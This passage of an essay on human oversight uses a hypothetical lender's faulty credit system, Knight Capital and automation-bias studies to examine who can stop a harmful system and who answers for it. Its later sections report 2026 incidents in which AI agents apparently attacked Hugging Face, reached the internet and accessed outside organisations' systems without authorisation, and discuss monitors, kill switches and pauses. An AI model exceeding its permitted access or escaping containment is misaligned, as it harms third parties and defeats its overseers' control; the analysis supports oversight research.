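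### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions that the person overseeing a system would need to meet in order to reduce it. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the lender.

| Condition | What the person needs | How the head of lending could lack it |
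|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The committee ignores the thresholds she proposes |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it | Her monthly report shows lending losses but not how many limits the system cut |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any course open to her and carry it out | She has so many other duties that she cannot keep her attention on this one |
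| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Her bonus rewards fast cuts, however many are wrong |

A person with only "pseudo-options" lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues give two examples: a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace where her actions are disregarded by default. The power she needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may need only the freedom to disregard the software's advice. She doesn't need perfect knowledge either, as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk.

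Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility, and that adding fitting intentions makes the person effective. On this view, a head of lending who meets the first three but does not care about wrongful cuts is useless as a safeguard, and is to blame for the cuts she ignores. If she cares a great deal but has no power, she is just as useless but is not to blame. An organisation must therefore secure the first three conditions to blame her fairly. If it also wants to prevent harm, it has to look at what it pays her for.

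The conditions work better as a checklist than as a measure. Power and knowledge come in degrees, and much depends on the word "sufficient".

People also seem to notice when their role gives them no real control. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. These perceptions may be mistaken, but an overseer who believes that nothing she does affects the outcome has little reason to keep monitoring the system.

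### Control over one case and control over the system

An overseer may have causal power over single decisions or over how the system makes all of them. For single decisions, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes two roles by what happens if the human does nothing. If the process cannot produce a decision without her, she is in the loop and forms part of the decision. If the system decides by default and she can only prevent, change or override the result, she is on the loop and her role is corrective.

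*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further position, over the loop, in which a person sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. A person in the loop has the strongest control but is the slowest, and ends up rubber-stamping decisions as the number of cases grows. A person over the loop can handle any number of cases but discovers harm to individuals late.

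The analyst at the lender reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, or 12% of her queue. If the head of lending also spent the whole day checking cases, they would cover 24% between them, and the head would have no time to run the department. At this volume, a senior person cannot have meaningful control over single cases. Any meaningful control she has must be over the system's design, the limits on what it may do, and the decision to use it.

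### How much a reviewer contributes

Organisations nevertheless often rely on the reviewer of single cases, so it matters how much she actually contributes to the decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with information theory. If X is the system's recommendation and Z is the final decision, the reviewer's contribution is

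H(Z|X) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the decision, meaning our uncertainty about it before we know anything about the case. If there are two equally likely decisions, the entropy is one bit. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the system's recommendation. The reviewer scores 0 if she always follows the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict her decision, because all of it remains.

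Suppose the system recommends a cut in half of the analyst's cases and no cut in the other half, and she departs from its recommendations at random 2% of the time. The final decisions also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14

so her score is about 0.14. If she departs 20% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.72. With 400 cases a day, she scores 0.14 by changing 8 decisions and 0.72 by changing 80.

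Douer and Meyer's measure averages the human's share of responsibility over the cases a reviewer can expect to meet, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to one past outcome. Douer and Meyer found that the human's share is often low even when the human has major functions, such as making the final decision on every target of a weapon system. Their measure treats an operator who must approve each attack the same as one who can only abort it, because both can overrule the machine.

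Douer and Meyer (2019) then tested the measure in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, with two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The theoretical scores correlated strongly with how much the participants contributed and with how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. A low score can therefore mean that a person is rightly relying on a system that is better at the task.

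A high score can also be a sign of very bad reviewing. Suppose the system is right in 98% of cases, and its mistakes split evenly between the two recommendations.

| What the reviewer does | Decisions changed out of 400 | Score | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Corrects exactly the eight mistakes | 8 | 0.14 | 100% |
| Changes 2% at random | 8 | 0.14 | About 96% |
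| Changes 20% at random | 80 | 0.72 | About 79% |
| Tosses a coin for each case | About 200 | 1 | About 50% |
| Reverses everything | 400 | 0 | 2% |

Random overrides raise the score while making the decisions worse, and a perfect reviewer gets the same score as one who changes eight cases blindly. Douer and Meyer's model excludes such overrides because it assumes a rational reviewer, who knows how good the system is and departs from it only when her own information justifies doing so. But a lender that computes the score from its own logs cannot assume that its reviewers are like this. The measure is most useful when the score is low, because a score near zero nearly always means that the reviewer hardly affects the decisions, whatever is written on the approval form. A high score is reassuring only with separate evidence that her changes were right.

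### Why reviewers follow the machine

A reviewer can agree with a system that is wrong because of lack of time or automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation, or to miss what the system misses, when other evidence should prevail. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. If the lender's system flagged none of the wrongful cuts, a reviewer who relied on its flags would have made 12,000 errors of omission.

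*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of errors of commission from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

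These figures show that appointing a more experienced reviewer reduces the problem without removing it. They do not predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because the product did not exist and an error rate of 30% after a perfect start is unusually likely to mislead reviewers.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. The people who benefit most from the advice may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped considerably, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

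Adding a person can also fail to improve results when the model does well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, discusses an earlier experiment in which physicians who could consult GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, although the model performed well alone. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but this also gives a reviewer fewer chances to practise catching them. The 2026 study, in which an AI assistant made suggestions while physicians were talking to the patient, also found signs of overreliance.

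Holding reviewers accountable may not make them more careful. *Automation bias*, a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making some professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change how they flew. Pilots who reported feeling accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to feel accountable.

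Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in 2000 with students who performed simulated flight tasks. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as response time, did not have this effect. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to justify. A lender that questions its analyst only about her backlog holds her accountable for speed rather than accuracy. Similarly, the head of lending could become accountable mainly for losses if the board asks her about them every month but asks about wrongful cuts only after a scandal.

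### Policies that rely on the reviewer

Legislators have often assumed that a person can catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from many countries that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

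The first approach is the easiest to evade, because a decision is no longer "solely" automated once a person is nominally involved. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to say that a system has a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human does. It also says that people confuse a loop that only sends someone information with a process in which that person decides.

Green objects to the other approaches because people use their discretion badly. American judges regularly override pretrial risk scores, mostly to detain defendants whom the scores recommend releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's reasoning to reviewers does not reliably help and sometimes makes them trust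 wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Some European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. A manager could satisfy this guidance by telling reviewers to disagree more. The table of reviewers shows how that would affect accuracy if they had no better information. Green recommends improving a system that needs many overrides, or no longer using it.

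His second criticism is that policies relying on oversight move the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of all three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. Yet by his own account the system misidentified people 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had adopted it.

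Some evidence counts against Green's view. He cites a study of child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their system's errors, and Sterz and colleagues mention other operators who caught mistakes. Reviewers sometimes do better if they record their own judgment before they see the system's. Green accepts that such methods may help but doubts they can solve the underlying problem, which is that organisations buy these systems because the systems outperform people, and then ask people to check them.

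His criticism is also narrower than the title suggests. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment the system produces a particular prediction or decision. He favours "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify its decision in writing, show evidence that any proposed human review works, and obtain public approval before using a system. His evidence therefore counts against relying on the analyst, but not against giving the head of lending control over design and deployment. If anything, it supports giving the head of lending that control, since he thinks leaders escape blame for design and deployment decisions.

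### Free to disagree on paper

Reviewers may have time, skill and formal authority and still be unable to disagree. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days older patients would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has maintained that the tool is only a guide and does not decide coverage. On paper, employees could recommend a longer stay.

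In November 2023, STAT News reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set a target for keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, down from 3%. For a projected stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could give one patient an extra day only by shortening other patients' stays.

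Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota that month, alleging that the company disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

If the employees were penalized for disagreeing with the system, they had what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options. Someone who will lose her job for disagreeing can still disagree, and may deserve some blame if she does not, but most of the blame belongs to whoever made agreement the target. A reviewer measured by agreement with the system is accountable for the wrong thing, and her contribution score would be close to zero by design.

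The complaint also shows how little a senior manager may learn from appeals. It alleges that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial and that over 90% of appeals succeed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the plaintiffs are too quick to treat 90% as the algorithm's error rate. A manager who counted only reversals would see about 18 mistakes and would not know how many of the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

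### What a senior person can shape

The person who sets such targets has a kind of control that no reviewer has. So does whoever decides how many cases each analyst receives, what the system may do without approval, and which customers it applies to. These decisions affect every case, and a senior manager can make them during office hours.

Suppose the head of lending had required someone to confirm every automatic cut after the first 500 in a day. That limit would have prevented at least 11,000 of the weekend's 12,000 cuts with nobody at work, whereas even the most diligent analyst could have prevented only 800. To set it, she needed to know roughly how many cuts a normal day brings, but she did not need to foresee that a feed would change.

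She can also change the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot handle cyclists safely may still be under meaningful human control if it has a separate lane. The lender could similarly restrict its system to small changes or to customers with long records.

Another option is to send only some cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person picks one, and on certain tasks this makes the joint decisions more accurate. Someone has to choose that probability, and doing so is a better use of a senior manager's judgment than reviewing hundreds of cases a day.

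Such measures can cost the lender money. In a sudden recession, for example, the limit of 500 would delay justified cuts. The head of lending has the control she needs only if she is allowed to accept that loss on the lender's behalf. If the finance director can remove the limit whenever it becomes expensive, he has the control, and perhaps he should be the person named on the file.

Control over design can also turn into rubber-stamping. A head of lending who signs a long validation report every quarter after reading only the summary is in much the same position as an analyst with 72 seconds per case. The experiments on automation bias tested people judging single cases, so they do not show that managers are any better at judging reports.

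A senior manager has more time than an analyst, but she needs considerable knowledge to use it well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general should consider the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether conditions require closer supervision, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because a procedure requires it. The head of lending would need a comparable list, and enough training to recognise a bad answer to any item on it.

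### Seeing in time

Information that arrives after the harm is of little use to her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a person who reviews overall performance needs a record of what the system did, not only of what it predicted. At the lender, this means the number of limits the system cut. An hourly count would have shown a jump to 12,000, but it would have missed the funeral rule, which affected few people at a time. To find that rule, someone would have had to compare groups of customers. The person who monitors the system while it runs also needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, or she will soon learn to ignore it.

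Even an organisation with great technical expertise can be slow to learn what its own systems have done. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 concerns an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

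Those dates show that for a week after the attack ended, a person accountable for the agents would have had nothing to act on unless she knew more than her company did. She could be to blame for that only if she should have arranged for someone to watch the agents more closely. The dates do not show whether OpenAI could have found out sooner.

### Evidence that the vendor holds

Another difficulty for the head of lending is that much of what she needs to see belongs to another company. Piernot and Ana Jankov point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies which connect their software to an outside AI service often record little beyond the inputs and outputs. Their logs may omit the version of the model, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, and any later processing of the result. The provider may also update or replace the model,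 so that a system the company tested in spring behaves differently in autumn. Without a record of versions and changes, the company may be unable to establish which configuration produced a disputed decision.

The lender could then prove that a customer's income arrived as one figure and that the system recommended a cut, but it might not be able to find out whether the vendor had changed the model on Thursday. The head of lending also can't assume that her own company made the important decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. If the lender nearly always follows the vendor's score, her control over the lender's procedures may matter less than it seems.

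Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think designers and producers must not make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. The head of lending cannot rely on the vendor to honour this moral obligation, but she may be able to write it into the contract. The contract could require the vendor to keep records of each version, give notice before changing the model, let the lender test every update, and hand over relevant logs after a failure. A small lender may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. Its head of lending can still refuse to use the model, provided the decision is hers and the lender could keep setting credit limits without it.

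## Halting: the authority, the means and the time to stop a system

Once limits and contracts have failed and a system is doing harm, the only power the named person has left is to stop it. A job description that lets the head of lending "suspend automated decisions" gives her only part of that power. She needs the right to stop the system without anyone's permission, a mechanism that works on the system as the lender actually runs it, and enough time to use that mechanism.

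Any of these can be missing. If the chief executive must agree to a halt and he is on a ten-hour flight, she has no right to stop anything until he lands. A veto over new thresholds would not help her here, just as it would not help with the changed feed. If only the vendor's engineers can switch off the model, and their support desk opens on Monday, she has the right to stop it but not the means. The lender could solve this by letting her block all changes to customers' limits in its own software. The vendor's model would go on recommending cuts, but they would not take effect.

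Time is the hardest of the three to provide. If the system makes all its cuts in a ten-minute batch at 3 a.m., 12,000 limits will be wrong before she wakes, however well her switch works.

### How harm builds up before a stop

If harm occurs at a steady rate, the amount that occurs before a stop is

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the wrongful cuts came evenly over 48 hours, at 250 an hour. The first complaint reaches the head of lending after ten hours, she takes an hour to decide, and the switch takes another hour to work. By then the system has cut 3,000 limits. An instant switch would have spared 250 of those customers. An automatic count of cuts that alerted her after one hour instead of ten would have spared 2,250, so this lender should spend its money on detection first.

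The relation gives the number of customers affected, but not how long each one has reduced credit. Stopping the system prevents new cuts, but the limits it has already cut stay low until someone restores them. If the lender stopped the system after 12 hours and restored every limit immediately, customers would have had reduced credit for a total of 18,000 hours. If it did so after 48 hours, the total would be 288,000 hours, which is sixteen times the harm by this measure from running the system four times as long.

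### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The company accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

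Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. On that server, a signal meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

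That is roughly $10 million a minute. If the rate was steady, a decision ten minutes earlier would have saved about $100 million. The true figure may have been higher, since one of Knight's attempted repairs made the fault worse. The loss depended on share prices as well as the number of trades, so the average is only a rough guide to the loss in any particular minute.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the software. The market opened at 9:30, so someone who read the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

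When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident or for halting the software when it behaved abnormally. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then started to run on those servers too.

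Knight's staff were trying to repair the system before stopping it, so stopping it depended on a correct diagnosis. To disconnect the software from the market, they would have needed to know only that something was badly wrong, which senior staff could see from the firm's positions. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but it did not identify anyone who had the authority to do so that morning.

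Even good guidance would not have prevented all of the harm. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing by almost $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Only an automatic stop could have acted so quickly, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

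Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on market access.

### Why people with authority do not stop

Most alarms are less clear than Knight's, and stopping for a false one has a cost. Let C be the cost of stopping, L the harm that would occur if the alarm is real and the system keeps running, and p the probability that the alarm is real. Stopping is worth it when p × L is greater than C, or when

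p > C / L

Suppose Knight would have lost $1 million in business by disconnecting for ten minutes to check. Ten more minutes of the fault cost about $100 million. Disconnecting would then have been worthwhile even if the chance of a real fault was only slightly above 1%. When leaving a faulty system running is this expensive, a sensible person will stop it for many alarms that turn out to be false.

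People in organisations often do not act this way, because C and L do not fall on them equally. If the head of lending suspends the system for a false alarm, she gets into a good deal of trouble, because the finance director can see what the suspension cost and knows who ordered it. If the alarm was real, she gets little credit, because nobody sees the thousands of cuts she prevented.

Repeated false alarms can make people less likely to stop a system, as they did with the Therac-25's operators, who got used to pressing a key to proceed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reports a similar problem in its own training. Automated monitors flagged some training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, because a model could cheat in them or they had other defects. Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed these flags as false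 positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

A stop can also harm the people who depend on the system. When the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected, the pilots had to take over a more difficult task than the one it had been doing. Suspending an AI model can also harm customers, though less severely. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Anthropic suspended its latest models in the same month that it had opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations.

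The lender can reduce this harm by making smaller stops possible. If the head of lending can suspend credit cuts but leave increases running, a customer who needs more credit for an emergency is not denied it because of a fault that affects other people. The head of lending will also find it easier to order a stop that inconveniences few people.

Commercial pressure raises C further. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening security in its research had caused "great cost and delays". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). A manager who stops a system under such pressure may be giving up something the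 whole company wants.

### Making the power usable

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, without having to prove that the defect is serious. The line stops when the car reaches a fixed point unless the leader has resolved the problem and decided to keep the line moving. Many employers in dangerous industries also tell their staff that anyone may stop a job they believe is unsafe.

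A written right to stop a system is not enough if people expect to be punished for using it. Stopping a system can be worthwhile even when the alarm is probably false, so a lender has to judge the head of lending by what she could know when she gave the order. If it penalizes her for every false alarm, it gives her a reason to wait until she is sure.

OpenAI has adopted a rule with the same default as Toyota's. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team that is still unsure therefore has to stop, whereas Knight's team kept trading while it was unsure. The rule also protects whoever pauses the activity, because they can point to it if the alarm turns out to be false.

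The stop mechanism also has to work, and people may not find out that it doesn't until they need it. According to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's "kill switch" failed during an incident that September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes Control Room, a central stop system that the company introduced later. The software that runs a research model has to check that the task still has clearance before the model can produce output. OpenAI says output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If Control Room fails, research on the most advanced models stops until the system works again.

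When a stop is this fast, nearly all the delay comes before it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. If they use the full hour, the stop itself takes less than 1% of the total time. At the rate Knight lost money, that hour would have cost over $600 million. However, the monitoring model can also order a stop directly through Control Room, which could remove most of the delay when it detects the problem.

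### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their training or testing in 2026. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) noted that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the date the pause ended.

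Anthropic's first pause came after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In November, the company delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes the conditions of that delay.

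| What the company paused | Reason | Time from event to pause | Whether work resumed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some research use of its models from July, and two weeks of reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | At least a week after the attack ended | Partly, by 18 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models | Internet access by a research model, 20 September | Same day, by OpenAI's count | Yes, on 1 October | The Tribune |
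| Anthropic: all cybersecurity evaluations | Unauthorised access, first in April | About three months after the first incident, but the same day that reviewers found suspicious records | Yes, by 31 August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | The same incidents | Not stated | Mostly, by 31 August | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard, not an incident | No triggering event | Planned for January 2027 | UA.News |

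In August OpenAI also had its largest planned training run on hold, which it restarted on the 28th.

These cases are good evidence that leading developers can halt training and testing when they decide to. They are weaker evidence that developers can halt systems customers rely on, since interrupting a training run doesn't cut off anyone's service. Anthropic's November delay is a different kind of case, because postponing a run is much easier than stopping a system that is already doing harm. Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

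Anthropic's July decision compares well with Knight's. Almost all of the delay was in detecting the problem. When its reviewers found records suggesting that a model might have reached the internet, the company stopped every cybersecurity evaluation that day, before it had identified the three incidents. It identified them the next day.

None of these accounts names a person who made the decision. The companies write that "we" paused, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule assigns the duty to teams. A forum asking why a pause came late or ended early would not know whom to summon.

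Outsiders also struggle to check the pauses. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is sufficient. It accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

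Similar doubts apply to repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

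### Responsibility for letting a system run

A person who can halt a system can be responsible for harm that she did nothing to start. If the head of lending has the authority, the means and the time to stop the system, and watching it is part of her job, she is responsible for letting it run once she knows, or should know, that it is doing harm. She cannot excuse herself by saying that the data team changed the feed, since from that point on the cuts continue partly because she allows them to.

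Her responsibility for failing to stop the system covers only the harm that a competent person in her post would have prevented. In the example above, she could have stopped the system after 12 hours and 3,000 cuts. If she ignored the complaint and it ran for all 48 hours, she is to blame for letting the other 9,000 happen. She may also be to blame for some of the first 3,000 if she should have arranged for an earlier warning, but a forum should judge that failure separately.

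The standard has to cover stopping too readily as well as stopping too late. If a board punishes her only for late stops, she will suspend the system at every odd reading, and customers will lose a service they need. But a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary should count as a proper use of her power.

The accountable person's power to halt a system does not make her responsible for letting it run if the harm is over before anyone can know about it. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The software was publicly available for about an hour, until the library hosting it automatically removed it. Anthropic's review began later, so its decision to stop all evaluations could not have protected those systems.

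Any blame must then rest on an earlier decision, such as running the system without an automatic limit or without anyone watching. The rule that Knight broke required the firm's chief executive to certify its controls every year. He signed the certificate in March 2012, about five months before the failure. The SEC found that he believed the controls complied with the rule, so whether he deserves blame depends on what he should have asked before signing.

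The same applies to a lender that makes its cuts in a ten-minute batch at 3 a.m. The head of lending is not to blame for sleeping through it, but she can be to blame for letting it start if she knew how fast it ran and had the power to cap it or move it to office hours.

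## Answering for what other people and machines did

Suppose the head of lending had started her job on the Monday after the faulty weekend. She would have neither caused the 12,000 cuts nor had a chance to prevent them. But if the regulator rang that afternoon, she should still answer its questions about them. New government ministers likewise answer in parliament for programmes their predecessors designed, and this isn't treated as an admission of fault.

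### What a role can require

Duff's distinction between answerability and liability explains why this is reasonable. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he describes responsibility as something a person has *for* a thing, *to* somebody, and *as* the holder of some position. For example, a lecturer is answerable to her students for her lectures, but a stranger on a train has no right to demand that she explain them. Similarly, the head of lending is answerable to the regulator for the credit system as soon as she takes up the post. If the regulator went on to blame her, the fact that she had only just started would be a complete defence.

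Duff was writing mainly about people who answer for their own conduct, so applying his theory to someone who did nothing extends it. But giving an account is something a person does. From Monday she can question the data team, read the logs, ask the vendor what changed and write to the customers, and she is at fault if she does this badly. So a person can owe an account of an outcome she neither caused nor could have prevented, as long as she has the means to find out what happened.

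The head of lending can require her colleagues to supply the facts, and can commit the lender to restoring limits and adding checks. These powers distinguish her from a press officer, who could read out the same facts. If she has neither power, the regulator should ask for someone else.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think that responsibility without fault can go beyond the duties of a post. Bernard Williams introduced the idea of *agent-regret* in *Moral Luck* (1976) with the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Any bystander can regret that the child died, but the driver also regrets that *he* killed the child, and will probably want to do something for the parents. His friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

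A sceptic can reply that this describes a feeling but doesn't show that the driver owes anything. We may prefer drivers who feel terrible because they tend to drive carefully, even if the feeling is mistaken in this case. Agent-regret also requires having been a cause of what happened. An engineer who altered the feed with every reasonable precaution might feel it, but a head of lending who started on Monday has nothing of her own to regret.

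In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf compares two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. She thinks they are equally blameworthy, but would find it disturbing if the unlucky driver felt no worse than the lucky one. She explains this by describing a nameless virtue, the willingness to accept more responsibility for the effects of one's actions than one strictly owes. She likens it to generosity, which involves giving more than justice requires.

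The comparison also shows why an institution can't depend on this virtue. The head of lending's apology is generous only if customers have no right to demand it, and in that case they have no complaint when a less virtuous manager refuses to apologize. A lender could also exploit the virtue by putting its most conscientious employee's name on its worst system and letting her volunteer for the blame.

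In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), David Enoch argued that a person may have a duty, and not just a willingness, to take responsibility for some things she is not responsible for. These things lie just outside what she does but close enough to concern her, such as the accidental results of her actions or the behaviour of her children. If she takes responsibility for them, she becomes responsible, much as someone who promises acquires a new obligation. If a six-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, his mother can take responsibility for it, and she then owes the neighbour an apology and probably a new window. A passer-by with no connection to the child could not take responsibility in this way.

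This fits the head of lending better, since what a department does is plausibly close enough to concern its head. But if the mother has a duty to take responsibility, it is unclear what actually taking it adds. The neighbour could already complain if the mother shrugged, so perhaps the mother owed the apology all along. Enoch could reply that the complaint would be about the shrug and not the window, just as someone who ought to make a promise and refuses has done wrong without breaking a promise.

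Trystan Goetze applied a similar idea to computing in *Mind the Gap* (2022). He thinks computing professionals are *morally entangled* with the systems they design, meaning that they are so closely connected with what the systems do that they ought to take responsibility for the harm even when they are not to blame, as parents do when their child causes harm. An advantage of his account is that it explains why engineers owe someone who has been hurt more than the answer "nobody could have predicted it."

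However, many people have a connection of this kind with a modern system. The vendor's engineers are entangled with the credit model, and so perhaps is a volunteer who wrote part of its mathematical library ten years ago. Entanglement gives all of them a reason to step forward, but a customer still doesn't know whom to call, or what to do if everyone waits for someone else. The new head of lending has had little time to become entangled with the model.

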